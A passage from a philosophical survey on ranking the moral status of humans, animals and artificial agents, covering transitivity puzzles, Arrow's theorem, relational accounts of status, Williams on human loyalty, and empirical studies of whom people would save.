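Horta replies that people who find this principle attractive could adopt another one, such as giving priority to the people who actually exist. That principle may favour whichever of A and B is the actual world. But we would then be comparing outcomes together with facts about which of them is actual, and Horta thinks such comparisons need not be circular. Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Horta*, counts such principles as essentially comparative too, so he and Horta disagree partly about what belongs to an outcome.

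Horta's objection to the spectrum argument is more practical. Giving up transitivity lets us keep every judgment about pairs, but it doesn't settle which life to choose from the whole series. If we pick life M, in the middle, we have to say that M is better than both of its neighbours, L and N. Yet the reasons that make M better than N also seem to make L better than M. People who accept transitivity can also face this problem, but Horta thinks they have more ways to deal with it. He concludes that our intuitions are inconsistent, and doubts that they track a moral reality independent of us.

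Temkin largely agrees that rejecting transitivity doesn't solve the problem, but says that the truth may not provide the answers we want. He also denies that the judgments contradict each other. John can love Mary, and Mary can love Tim, without John loving Tim, and "better than" might work the same way. But this is little help to a rescuer who has to choose from the whole series.

### Holding the alternatives fixed

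*Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* (Handfield) suggests a less drastic interpretation of comparison-dependent value. We ask which things are better *given a particular set of alternatives*, and test for transitivity within that set.

Suppose the stranger ranks above the dog and the dog above the robot when all three are in the building, but the robot ranks above the dog once the stranger has escaped. Each ranking is transitive, and we get a contradiction only if we combine judgments from different situations. Handfield thinks Temkin's examples combine judgments in this way. In Parfit's case, for instance, we compare A with A+ when only those two are available, then A+ with B, and then A with B.

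On Handfield's interpretation, any limited set of alternatives includes at least one that is not worse than any other. But this interpretation makes past comparisons less useful. Someone who finds that apples are better than bananas, and bananas better than carrots, can't infer how apples compare with carrots when the alternatives change. The car buyer's six comparisons would be unreliable for the same reason. Even a judgment that one thing is better than another might be reversed when a third becomes available. Temkin therefore thinks the consequences are serious whether transitivity is false or merely fails to apply across different sets of alternatives.

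Handfield also argues that comparison-dependence fits badly with a complete ranking. If all items had fixed places in a transitive order, we could number each one by its position, and these numbers would behave just like values that the items had by themselves. He suggests that someone who denies that things have such values must accept either circular rankings or unranked pairs, and he prefers unranked pairs because many philosophers already accept them. He does not claim that this argument is decisive, and a number can represent a being's position without explaining why the being has it.

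### Circles from fixed scores

The Internal Aspects View may not rule out circles either. Muñoz separates three ideas that philosophers often combine: a better thing has a higher score, a thing's score stays the same whatever we compare it with, and we can arrange scores in a line, like ordinary numbers. Transitivity follows from all three together, but a view with only the first two still treats value as internal.

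Scores with several parts may not put beings in a consistent order. Suppose we score three beings on several intrinsic capacities and rank one above another if it scores higher on most of those capacities. The first may then rank above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first.

| Capacity | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Reasoning | 2 | 1 | 3 |
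| Memory | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A scores higher than B on emotion and reasoning, B scores higher than C on emotion and memory, and C scores higher than A on reasoning and memory. The ranking is circular, although no score changes and every capacity has the same weight in every comparison.

The circle comes from the rule for combining the scores. If we add them up instead, all three beings tie at 6. If we then raise A's score for emotion to 30, A comes first with 33. Under majority rule, however, C still beats A, because C is ahead on two of the three capacities. Muñoz thinks it would be ridiculous to insist that C must be better in a case like this, and uses majority rule only to show what is possible.

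Handfield describes another rule that produces a circular ranking. He invents the word "ertnog" and says that the taller of two objects is more ertnog if their heights differ by at least two inches, and otherwise the heavier one is. We can adapt this rule to beings by replacing height with the ability to plan and weight with the ability to feel.

| Being | Planning | Feeling |
|---|---|---|
| D | 11 | 5 |
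| E | 12 | 4 |
| F | 13 | 3 |

D ranks above E, and E above F, because the two in each pair are close in planning and the first feels more. But F ranks above D because it is 2 points ahead in planning. This rule is more plausible than majority rule, because someone might think that a large difference in planning outweighs any difference in feeling, while a small one hardly matters.

Muñoz explains spectrum arguments in the same way. Imagine 100 populations, each ten times as large as the one before but with a slightly lower quality of life. Suppose total well-being decides which of two populations is better when their quality of life is similar, and quality of life decides when it differs hugely. Each population would then be better than the one before it, but the first would be better than the last. Temkin would say that a population's value changes with the comparison. Muñoz says that each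 population keeps the same scores for total well-being and quality of life, but a large difference in quality stops the total from affecting the result. He prefers his description because a vast amount of well-being is still a good feature of a population, even when it doesn't decide the comparison. But he admits that if two theories agree about what is better than what, there may be no real difference between them.

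Persson argues in a different way that internal value allows violations of transitivity. He relies on the fact that small physical differences may not affect how something feels. Suppose that three pinpricks have strengths of 1, 2 and 3, and a person feels a difference only when the strengths differ by at least 2. The first and second pricks are equally painful to her, and so are the second and third, but the third hurts more than the first. If a pain is bad because of how it feels, "equally bad" is not transitive. Persson concludes that "better than" isn't transitive either.

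Temkin objects that on an internal view the second pinprick has just one value, which can't equal the values of both the first and the third if those differ. Perhaps the values only seem equal because they are too close to tell apart. Persson rejects this because he doesn't think a pain can be worse in a way that nobody feels. Even if he is right about equality, the pinpricks don't produce a circle of "better than", because the first is better than the third but neither pinprick is better in the other two pairs. Persson therefore needs more than this example to explain the circles in Temkin's cases.

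The two tables show that intrinsic grounding does not guarantee an order. Even with it, we need a suitable rule for combining a being's good-making properties. An order does not require intrinsic grounding either. Muñoz points out that a baseball team's number of wins depends on how it did against other teams. But the number is the same whichever team we compare it with, so a ranking by wins is transitive.

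### Many valuers and Arrow's theorem

If value depends on people's attitudes, we have to combine different people's rankings instead of rankings on different dimensions. Suppose the three residents of a town want a single ranking of the stranger, the dog and the robot, but disagree about the order.

| Resident | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Stranger | Dog | Robot |
| Ben | Dog | Robot | Stranger |
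| Chloe | Robot | Stranger | Dog |

Ana and Chloe rank the stranger above the dog. Ana and Ben rank the dog above the robot. Ben and Chloe rank the robot above the stranger. Each resident's ranking is consistent, but the majority's ranking is circular, a result known as Condorcet's paradox.

The town could try a different voting rule. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about all rules that use only people's rankings. Suppose there are at least three items and a finite number of valuers, at least two, each with a complete and transitive ranking that may include ties. No rule can always produce a complete and transitive collective ranking while meeting all of these conditions:

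1. **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. **The Pareto principle.** If every valuer ranks A above B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
3. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The collective ranking of A and B depends only on how each valuer ranks A and B.
4. **No dictator.** There is no valuer whose strict preferences always become the collective ranking, whatever the others think.

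Majority rule meets the last three conditions, but for some combinations of rankings it produces a circle. Awarding points by position always produces an order, but it violates independence. Suppose five valuers rank a dog, a robot and a cat, giving 2 points for first place, 1 for second and none for third. Three rank them dog, robot, cat, and two rank them robot, cat, dog. The robot gets 7 points and the dog 6. If the last two valuers move the cat to the bottom, the dog overtakes the robot by 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about which of those two is better.

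Arrow's theorem is a problem for a subjectivist who wants to derive one ranking for everybody from many people's attitudes, but not for someone who thinks each valuer simply has a separate ranking. There are several ways to respond to the problem, and each gives up something Arrow assumed.

### Ranking only what everyone agrees on

The town could rank one being above another only when all the residents do. The resulting order is transitive but may be incomplete, as with Rabinowicz's permissible orderings, so this solution gives up Arrow's requirement that the ranking cover every pair. Korsgaard's ban on adding together what is good for different creatures also means giving up that requirement.

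Requiring unanimity gives little guidance when people disagree. Ana, Ben and Chloe disagree about every pair, so their collective ranking is empty. In a larger town, one person who preferred robots to people would stop the stranger from ranking above the robot, even if everyone else disagreed.

The same approach works for dimensions of value. In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz defend the principle that one thing is better than another if it is better on one dimension and at least as good on all the others. Ruth Chang objects that too much of one good can upset the balance of a whole. If a life scores 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning, raising its pleasure to 100 might make it lopsided, and perhaps worse.

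Hedden and Muñoz answer that if balance matters, we should count it as another dimension, scored, for example, as minus twice the difference between pleasure and meaning. The original life then scores (50, 50, 0) and the lopsided one (100, 50, −100), so the lopsided life is no longer at least as good on every dimension. This protects the principle, but each added dimension is another respect in which beings can differ, so the principle is likely to rank fewer pairs of them.

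### Restricting the permitted rankings

We can also avoid circles by excluding some rankings. Suppose every resident places the three beings on a line, with the stranger at one end, the dog in the middle and the robot at the other. Each resident has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it, so nobody ranks the dog last. With an odd number of such residents, majority rule always gives a transitive ranking.

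Chloe's ranking breaks this rule because she puts the robot first and the dog last. If she changes it to robot, dog, stranger, the circle disappears. Ana and Chloe then disagree about every pair, so Ben decides each one, and the result is dog, robot, stranger. Most people would find this order unacceptable, so consistency alone doesn't make a ranking good.

The restriction also needs a justification. A subjectivist who bases value on actual attitudes can't ignore Chloe's attitude merely because it causes a circle. One who appeals to better-informed attitudes could exclude it if it rests on a mistake. A fitting-attitude theorist could call it unfitting to put the dog last. But better information may not remove every ranking that helps cause a circle, and a theory of which attitudes are fitting may largely settle the order before anyone's attitudes are counted.

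### Comparing strengths of preference

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only the order of each person's preferences. We may get a different result if we also consider how strong those preferences are. Muñoz uses the following numbers for three people choosing snacks, and they fit the residents equally well.

| Resident | Stranger | Dog | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 2 | 1 |
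| Chloe | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **11** | **7** | **3** |

The residents rank the beings as before, but the totals put the stranger first, the dog second and the robot third, because Ana's strong preferences outweigh the weaker preferences of the other two residents.

These totals assume that one unit means the same for everyone. Suppose we discover that Ben is reserved, and that each of his points should count for ten. His scores become 0, 20 and 10. The totals are now 11 for the stranger, 25 for the dog and 12 for the robot, so the dog comes first and the stranger last. Or suppose we decide that everyone should have equal influence, and give each person's favourite 1 point, their second choice half a point and their last choice none. All three then get 1.5 points. Each person's ranking is the same in all three cases, but the results differ because we compared the strength of people's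 preferences differently each time.

Arrow doubted that such comparisons are possible. Muñoz quotes his remark that it "seems to make no sense" to add one individual's utility to another's. People do make rough comparisons, as when they judge that a child's terror matters more to her than a mild annoyance matters to her brother. It is harder to compare how strongly two people care about the rank of dogs, since there may be no shared experience or behaviour to measure this by.

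### Who counts as a valuer

Before applying any of these methods, we have to decide whose preferences to include. Suppose three humans rank humans above dogs, and four dogs rank dogs above humans. A majority vote puts humans first if only the humans' preferences are included, but dogs first if all seven are.

A dog may prefer its owner to a stranger, or food to a toy, but it probably doesn't rank beings by how much they matter. Arrow's theorem assumes that every valuer has a complete ranking of the items, so it doesn't apply directly to a dog with only a few relevant preferences. Infants and some humans with severe cognitive impairments are in the same position. If only those with complete rankings had a say, a society could rank all of these beings without considering their points of view.

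We could also consider how well things go for a dog instead of asking for its ranking. Hedden and Muñoz note that in social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, individuals' levels of welfare serve as the dimensions. An animal can have a level of welfare without an opinion about moral status. But this method ranks outcomes, and to add up the levels we still have to decide how much a dog's welfare should count, which Singer and Kagan disagree about.

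Artificial agents raise the opposite problem, because a robot might produce a complete ranking on request even though nothing matters to it. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, as in Rabinowicz's model, such a robot might have preferences. On Korsgaard's view, nothing can be good or bad for the robot if it has no point of view, so its ranking would not be based on what is good or bad for it.

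The method also affects how much power artificial agents would have. Owe and colleagues' worry that digital subjects could outvote humans applies to majority rule, under which a thousand identical copies have a thousand votes. Under unanimity, extra copies make no difference, but a single agent that ranks robots first could prevent humans from ranking above them. If we add up strengths of preference, one agent with extremely strong preferences could outweigh everyone else. A designer who controlled the number of agents, or the content or strength of their preferences, could therefore control the result.

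If we exclude agents that someone built to favour their own kind, we need to explain why only the robots' bias disqualifies them, since evolution and upbringing also incline humans to favour humans. We could instead count a being's preferences only if the being itself matters, but for a subjectivist this is circular, because the preferences were supposed to determine who matters.

If existing valuers vote on whom to include, the result may still depend on who gets the first vote. Humans voting alone might exclude artificial agents, while a group that already included those agents might keep them. A fitting-attitude theorist doesn't need to settle who may vote, because whether an attitude is fitting doesn't depend on how many valuers hold it.

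## Whether a ranking based on relations binds everyone

A ranking can be consistent and still bind only some people. A dog's owner may rank it above all other dogs because they have lived together. That ranking isn't circular, but a passer-by has no reason to adopt it. If moral status is something everyone must respect, a ranking that holds only for the owner isn't a ranking of moral status. Moral individualists use this point to argue that relations can't confer status at all.

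### McMahan's argument

McMahan's argument relies on the difference between agent-neutral reasons, which everyone has, and agent-relative reasons, which belong only to those who stand in a certain relation.

1. A being's moral status gives reasons to everyone.
2. A relation gives reasons only to those who stand in it.
3. Therefore, relations cannot ground moral status.

McMahan applies this to Scanlon's suggestion that being "of human born" is a strong reason to give severely impaired humans the same status as other humans. He imagines morally sensitive Martians, who would have no reason based on shared humanity to treat an impaired human better than an animal with a similar mind. They might still treat her well out of respect for the people attached to her, much as they would treat a pet well out of respect for its owners. McMahan remarks that the difference has no practical effect, because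 only humans are moral agents. An artificial moral agent would change this, since it would be in the Martians' position.

The premise about status depends on what "agent-neutral" means. Philosophers often use the term for reasons that give everyone a common aim, such as reducing the number of killings. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* describes someone who can stop another person from killing two innocent people only by killing one herself. Those who believe in an absolute ban on killing the innocent say she must not do it, because each person should aim not to kill anyone herself, which makes the ban agent-relative. This kind of protection is central to full moral status, so status can't consist only in reasons that give everyone a common aim.

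McMahan can avoid the problem by keeping to his own definition of an agent-neutral reason as one that potentially applies to anyone. Everyone has a reason not to kill the stranger, even though each person's reason concerns her own conduct. Ridge (2005), in *Agent-neutral vs. agent-relative reasons*, separates the agent-neutral/agent-relative distinction from several similar ones, including the one between universal and non-universal reasons.

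The premise about relations is weaker, because a relational property need not be a relation to the person who has the reason. A child's being an orphan is relational, since an exact duplicate of the child might have living parents. But it can give a reason to anyone able to help, whereas the fact that a child is *mine* gives a special reason only to me. Bell (2023), in *Against Moral Individualism*, argues that both of the main ways of drawing the agent-neutral/agent-relative distinction allow relational properties to give agent-neutral reasons. Bell concludes that moral individualism is false, and that people who compare animals with impaired humans can't just assume that special relations don't affect status.

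McMahan could answer that an orphan has the same status as other children but needs more help. Bell's argument removes one reason for excluding relations, but it doesn't show that any relation raises a being's status.

Relations could also bind everyone if everyone stood in them. Vandieken (2022) discusses proposals that trace what we owe to each other to a "moral relationship" that resembles personal relationships but supports impartial duties. Critics say the relationship adds nothing to the explanation. For example, if people stand in it only because they are rational, we might as well say that rationality gives them their status. Such a relationship would also give a ranking with only two levels, persons and everything else.

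### Delon's account of relational status

Delon (2014), in *Moral Status, Final Value, and Extrinsic Properties*, argues that moral status implies final value and depends on the same properties as that value. Some final value is extrinsic because it depends on relational properties, and some beings with such value also have moral status. Their status therefore depends partly on relations. Delon accepts that final value alone is not enough for status, since nobody can wrong a painting.

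The doubtful step is the claim that moral status depends on the same properties as value. Suppose a dog had belonged to Princess Diana. Her admirers might value the dog for its own sake because it was hers, but its capacity for pain would explain why nobody may kick it. The dog would have final value and moral status, but its famous owner would contribute only to its value. Delon therefore has to show which relations affect our duties. He proposes two sources of such duties, vulnerability and reasonable partiality.

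Vulnerability depends on a being's surroundings. One of two identical children may be more vulnerable than the other because nobody looks after her, whereas a fragile vase is fragile everywhere because of its physical structure. Delon thinks everyone has a reason to protect the vulnerable and owes this protection directly to them. Children, for instance, have rights to care and basic education that adults lack. In *Against Moral Intrinsicalism*, Delon extends the point to farm and laboratory animals, which people have bred to be dependent. One of his examples, a cancer-prone laboratory mouse called the Harvard Oncomouse, fits his account poorly because an exact copy would be prone to cancer in any surroundings.

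Delon treats a being's status as the set of duties that people owe to it, and vulnerability affects status in that sense. But if status means how much a being's interests count, vulnerability doesn't affect it, because vulnerability changes only what the being needs. A bleeding patient, for example, has the first claim on a doctor's time but doesn't rank above the other patients.

Partiality seems a less promising source of a ranking that binds everyone, because a parent's special duties bind only the parent. Delon replies that close relationships help the people and animals in them to flourish, so it's reasonable for people to favour those close to them. Other people then should not interfere, and they may blame an owner who neglects a cat, because the neglect wrongs the cat itself. Parents also rely on schools, health care and other people's acceptance that they may put their own children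 first. So a relationship between two individuals can give everyone else a reason to enable one to care for the other.

Delon requires that partiality be "impartially endorsable". This rules out racial favouritism and prevents worshippers from giving a mountain a high moral status by calling it sacred. These limits are sensible, but they reduce the role of relations. An impartial judge deciding whether to endorse a relationship would presumably ask how it affected those involved, which depends largely on what they can feel and do.

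### What a passer-by owes to someone else's child or dog

Suppose a passer-by in a park finds a small girl who has wandered away from her father, and a dog that has slipped its lead. Both have fallen into a pond. If there is time, the passer-by should pull both out, and would have the same duty to an orphan and a stray.

The relationships matter once the girl and the dog are on dry land. The passer-by should take the girl back to her father, even if the passer-by would make an excellent parent. The passer-by should also return the dog to its owner, though it might be kind to take a stray home. If the father is starving the girl or the owner is beating the dog, the passer-by should try to get help. But the passer-by has no duty to pay for the girl's piano lessons or walk the dog every morning.

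McMahan's premise about relations is therefore too strong. Suppose the owner treats the dog well without caring much about it, while the dog pines whenever they are apart. The passer-by then has a reason to reunite them for the dog's sake, so McMahan can't explain every such case by saying that the passer-by returns the dog only for the owner's sake, as the Martians would respect people's pets. An individualist can trace this reason to the dog's capacity for attachment, but the passer-by wouldn't have that reason without the actual attachment.

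Suppose the girl and an orphan of the same age are both drowning, and there is time to save only one. Few people would say that the girl comes first because she has a father. His grief would be a reason to save her for *his* sake, and many would think it unfair to let his grief decide which child lives. If the choice is between the dog and an identical stray, the owner's grief might reasonably decide it, but the dog would again be saved for the owner's sake.

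Delon and Bell are right that relations can give reasons to everyone. But the example doesn't show that relations give everyone a reason to weigh one being's interests more heavily than another's equal interests, which is what a ranking by moral status would require. McMahan's conclusion could be true in this narrower sense even though his argument for it fails.

### Williams on loyalty to humans

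In his essay *The Human Prejudice*, the English philosopher Bernard Williams defended a preference for humans that only humans need to share. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, analyses and supports the essay. Like Korsgaard, Williams rejected the idea that anything matters from the point of view of the universe. He thought that humans matter more *to us*, and that we could act on this without claiming cosmic importance. Diamond (2018), in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, notes that he rejected the comparison of this preference with racism and sexism.

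Williams pointed out that racists and sexists who defend themselves usually cite some further difference, such as intelligence, which turns out to be an excuse, but "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without further support. Savulescu answers that this contrast is accidental. A racist could treat race as a basic reason, and people who favour humans could offer excuses, such as that only humans have souls. Grau replies that Williams was describing how people actually think, not how they must think. Still, an attitude can be unjust even if it is basic to someone's thinking.

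Williams also challenged those who rank beings by properties such as rationality or sentience to explain why these properties matter. If they matter because people care about them, being human matters for the same reason. If they are "simply better", we seem to need the universe's point of view again. This is a good challenge to rankings by rationality, but sentience is harder to dismiss. As Korsgaard argues, a dog's pain is bad for the dog, so it matters to someone even if no human cares.

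Some philosophers try to justify an impartial ranking by imagining an ideal observer who takes on everyone's experiences equally. Williams replied that anyone who really took on all the world's suffering would find it unendurable and want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu object that the observer would also experience the world's happiness. Grau doubts that this happiness would be much consolation. But the observer is only a device for giving equal interests equal weight, and it can serve that purpose even if no actual mind could bear the experience.

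### Benevolent alien rulers

Williams tested loyalty to humans by imagining aliens who are smarter and better than we are. They conclude that the universe would be better if they painlessly removed our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities, or removed us altogether. Williams suspected that philosophers who rank beings by their properties would have to collaborate with the aliens, because by those philosophers' own standards, refusing might be another self-serving prejudice.

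Williams compared human resistance with a people's defence of its culture against outsiders who want to absorb it. He thought loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea we already have. He knew that group loyalty often comes with lies and violence, but he could respect the sense of a rich and particular life it gives people.

Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge would ever decide that humanity had to be removed. But if removing humanity were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thinks we should side with what is right rather than with our species, just as we should reject "my country, right or wrong".

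Savulescu says that humans could resist out of self-interest, just as a soldier might have most reason to desert even if morality required him to fight. But he thinks we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line, and he accepts that on a view like his, smarter people have more of a right to live. Grau objects that the appeal to self-interest doesn't answer Williams's question, which was whether humans could justify resistance *morally*.

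An individualist could give a more direct answer than either of these. If all persons have a right not to be killed or remade against their will, wiser aliens have no more right to kill or remake us than clever people have to do so to others. We would need loyalty to our species only where nobody's rights were at stake, for example if the aliens persuaded everyone to stop having children. A utilitarian like Singer can't rely on such rights in the same way, so Williams's case challenges him more.

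### Loyalty without a ranking

Williams defends loyalty to humans rather than a ranking that everyone must accept. Grau allows that a non-human could have a moral status equal to or higher than a human's, and doesn't try to say how much being human should count. Loyalty also usually permits less than a higher rank would. A father may save his daughter before another child, but he may not use the other child in a dangerous experiment to find a cure for her. Loyalty to humans might likewise justify saving a human stranger before a dog without justifying experiments on dogs.

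The rescuer has other loyalties besides loyalty to humans. Williams's view doesn't determine whether loyalty to humans should outweigh loyalty to a dog that has lived with the rescuer for years.

Moral agents of another species could claim the same loyalty to their own kind. If aliens saved one of their own before a human, Williams would have no grounds for calling this a mistake. Each species could rank itself first, and the two would have to negotiate without a shared ranking. Grau mentions that Williams had earlier discussed the choice between a confederation and a non-aggression pact in such a case.

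Williams observed that oppressed human groups eventually speak for themselves, whereas other animals never will. An artificial agent able to argue for its own standing could demand a justification for the ranking, which animals cannot do.

An artificial agent could also claim to belong to the group that humans are loyal to. Savulescu imagines discovering that half the human population is made of silicon, and expects that we wouldn't be very bothered. He concludes that species membership doesn't matter to us. Grau replies that Williams relied on an everyday idea of a human being, not a biological one, and that our silicon neighbours would still fit it. An artificial agent that had long lived among people might then argue that it did too. If biology doesn't determine who counts as human, defenders of the human prejudice have to explain what does.

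### A person whom nobody loves

Suppose the stranger in the fire has no family or friends to miss her. The rescuer loves the dog, and a child loves the robot. If love raises a being's rank, the stranger could come last.

McMahan raises a similar problem for Raimond Gaita, who thinks all human beings are precious and irreplaceable, and that this idea has no foundation beyond our attachments. McMahan objects that this seems to set no objective limit on what can become precious through love. If so, a company could raise its robots' rank by designing them to be loved.

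One limit is that some things aren't fitting objects of deep love. McMahan imagines loving a garden snail as his best friend. He thinks making great sacrifices for it would be irrational, because a snail's mind is too simple for such a friendship. A defender of relational status could say the same about a robot that feels nothing. But dogs are fitting objects of love. McMahan quotes a memoir by George Pitcher, who wrote that he and his partner cared about the welfare of their two dogs as much as a devoted father cares about his child's.

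In some relational theories, being loved does not raise a being's rank. Delon thinks society should provide above all for children without caring families, so a lack of love can increase what others owe a child. This helps explain why neglected children have a special claim on us, but not why an unloved adult should rank above a loved dog.

**Relations add to a floor.** On this view, a being's intrinsic properties guarantee it a minimum status, and relations can only add to it. Häyry (2016), in *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive (Dis)Ability Ethics and Policies*, argues that neither Kittay's relational view nor McMahan's psychological one is enough by itself to support the conclusions each draws about infants with severe cognitive disabilities. That gives some reason to combine the two kinds of view. Let *f* be the floor and *r* the addition from relations, so that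 a being's status is

*S* = *f* + *r*.

Suppose the floor is 10 for the stranger, 5 for the dog and 0 for the robot. If relations can add at most 4, the dog can reach 9 and the robot 4, so the unloved stranger still comes first. Without such a limit, enough love could put the dog or the robot above her.

On this answer, rank still depends mostly on intrinsic properties. A popular person would also outrank a lonely one, by 14 to 10, unless relations raise only those who start below full status. Nor does the answer protect an abandoned human whose capacities are no greater than the dog's. Her status would be 5, while a loved dog's could be 9. *Profound Intellectual Disability and the Bestowment View of Moral Status* holds that humans who are not persons still deserve equal consideration because of a special relation to persons. An abandoned human would lack that relation if it were love, so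 to protect her it would have to be one she couldn't lose, such as being human.

**Relations hold between kinds.** On this view, rank depends on how humans as a kind stand to other humans and to dogs, whatever ties a particular individual has. The unloved stranger then doesn't lose rank, but the rescuer's love can't raise the dog above a stray, and the child's love can't raise the robot's rank either.

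The philosopher Stephen Mulhall holds a version of this view. He thinks severely impaired people are our fellow creatures because they are kept from sharing our common life by a kind of misfortune that all humans are prone to. McMahan answers that if sharing a common life is what counts, it shouldn't matter why someone is excluded from it. A guide dog takes a larger part in human life than some humans can. McMahan adds that if people's claims on us depend on how much we share with them, strangers from a very different culture would have weaker claims than our neighbours.

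Entire kinds can be unloved too. Not long ago, societies neglected many severely impaired people in dismal institutions. If social practice determines the status of each kind, these people had a lower status then than they have now, an implication McMahan finds plainly unacceptable. To avoid it, we have to explain why the relevant kind is "human" and not "severely impaired human", but a purely biological explanation is open to McMahan's comparison with race.

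Metz holds that the capacity for relations is enough, so a stranger can have full status even if nobody has ever befriended her. But her rank then comes from a capacity that an individualist could also appeal to, and not from her actual relationships.

Delon faces a similar difficulty in *Relational nonhuman personhood*. If moral rights depend on social recognition, as one view holds, then enslaved people seem to have no rights where society refuses to recognise them. Delon replies that enslaved people in the American South met all the conditions for participating in social life as persons, and that slavery was partly a failure to acknowledge this. The reply is convincing, but it depends on what enslaved people could do as well as on their relations to others.

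For humans who cannot care about anyone, Metz relies on how easily other people can include them in a "we". Like the appeal to shared humanity, this would rank an abandoned, severely impaired human above a much-loved dog with a similar mind. But both appeals depend on the impaired human's relation to other humans, so Martians or artificial agents could accept that humans have a reason to put her first without having that reason themselves.

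## How people and AI models rank humans, animals and machines

About four people in ten say they would save their own pet before a foreign tourist. Topolski, Weaver and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing between the Emotional Dog and the Rational Pal*, asked 573 people to imagine a bus about to hit a pet and a person, with time to save only one. The person was in turn a foreign tourist, a stranger from the same town, a distant cousin, a best friend, a grandparent and a sibling. Participants chose twice for each person, once with their own pet at risk and once with someone else's.

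### Pets and people at different distances

The paper reports most of its results separately for women and men, so the following shares of people who would save the animal are averages weighted by the number of each.

| Person in danger | Own pet | Someone else's pet |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign tourist | 40% | 13% |
| Stranger from the same town | 37% | 11% |
| Distant cousin | 23% | 7% |
| Best friend | 9% | 3% |
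| Grandparent | 4% | 2% |
| Sibling | 3% | 3% |

The paper's own text puts the last two figures for people's own pets slightly lower, at about 2 per cent.

The share of participants who said they would save a pet before a tourist tripled when the pet was their own. Who the human was mattered even more. Participants therefore did not rank animals by intrinsic properties alone, and relationships affect whom people say they would save.

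Choosing to save a pet over a tourist doesn't show that people think the pet has a higher moral status. Of those who saved the tourist and explained why, 91.9 per cent said that human life is more valuable. Of those who saved the pet, 59.7 per cent cited their bond with it, and only 1.9 per cent said that an animal's life is as important as a human's. That bond gives only the owner a reason to save the pet, so McMahan would say it has no bearing on the pet's moral status. Another 27 per cent of those who saved the pet avoided responsibility, for instance by saying that the tourist should have got out of the way.

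Topolski and colleagues think a fast emotional system in the brain led people to save the pet and a slower rational one led them to save the human. They infer this from participants' explanations, which are weak evidence of how people decided, since "Human life is more valuable" may be just as automatic a response as "I love my pet".

The sample may also overstate attachment to pets, since about three-quarters of participants owned a pet and some came from a social website for pet owners. The humans always appeared in the same order, from the most distant to the closest, which may have encouraged people to change their answers step by step. The choices were also hypothetical, and Topolski and colleagues warn that people might behave quite differently in a real emergency.

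Vulnerability can matter as well as attachment. Topolski and colleagues describe a 2002 study in which S. P. Cohen asked 16 people whom they would rescue first from an overturned boat. Seven chose their pet and five their partner. Ten of the 16 said they had chosen whoever was least able to save themselves, which fits Delon's view that vulnerability gives a being a claim to protection. But Cohen recruited them through a New York veterinary clinic, and 16 people are too few to generalise from.

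### Children and adults

People favour humans over animals more strongly when the animals are not a particular person's pet. *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (Wilks and Caviola, 2021) cites the Moral Machine experiment, in which Awad and colleagues (2018) posed dilemmas about self-driving cars. The two strongest preferences worldwide were for saving humans over animals and for saving the greater number.

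Wilks and Caviola set these two preferences against each other. They asked 207 children aged five to nine and 222 American adults which of two sinking boats to save when only one could be saved. One boat carried humans and the other carried dogs or pigs, in numbers from 1 to 100. Participants could also answer "can't decide". When the choice was between one human and one animal, they answered as follows.

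| Group and choice | Human | Animal | Can't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children, human or dog | 35% | 28% | 37% |
| Adults, human or dog | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| Children, human or pig | 57% | 18% | 25% |
| Adults, human or pig | 93% | 3% | 4% |

When choosing between one human and 100 dogs, 71 per cent of the children saved the dogs and 61 per cent of the adults saved the human. The claim in the paper's summary that "almost all" adults saved the human overstates this result. A substantial minority of adults may value a large enough number of dogs above one person.

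Children and adults gave humans, dogs and pigs similar ratings for intelligence and sentience (the ability to feel), so different beliefs about animals' minds do not explain the gap between the two age groups. Within each group, people who saw a larger difference in intelligence between humans and animals favoured humans more. Beliefs about sentience did not predict people's choices, although many philosophers base moral status on sentience.

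Children who regularly spent time with dogs also favoured dogs more than other children did. Wilks and Caviola scored each person from about −15 (always favouring dogs) to about 15 (always favouring humans). Children who regularly spent time with dogs averaged −2.3, and other children averaged 2.4. This doesn't prove that contact changes how children rank dogs, because families who like dogs are more likely to have one. In a smaller second study, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

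In the second study, children and adults said what "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would do. Children again favoured humans much less than adults did, which suggests that the first result did not just reflect which animals they liked. Wilks and Caviola propose that people learn to put humans far above animals during adolescence, as they discover how society uses animals. They found no change between the ages of five and nine, but they didn't test teenagers, so this remains a hypothesis.

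Children might care less than adults about species or about differences in intelligence. *Becoming speciesist*, by Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, separates these explanations by varying both the species and the cognitive capacity of the individuals in danger. Children may also care less about how useful animals are to humans. *Is speciesism inevitable?*, a researcher's article on the website of the Vegan Society, an advocacy group, reports some support for this idea from a study in which children aged six to eleven decided the order in which to give medicine to 19 animals, one of them a human. If so, adults' rankings depend more than children's on a relation, the animal's usefulness to humans.

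### Minds or species

Humans and animals differ in both species and mental capacity, so an ordinary choice between them can't show which difference people care about. In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) separated the two by describing chimpanzees with minds equal or superior to those of some humans. In one study, 253 Americans chose whether to give life-saving medicine to a human or a chimpanzee, and could also say that saving either was equally right.

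| Whose mental capacities are higher? | Human first | Equally right | Chimpanzee first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human's | 85.0% | 13.4% | 1.6% |
| Neither's | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% |
| The chimpanzee's | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

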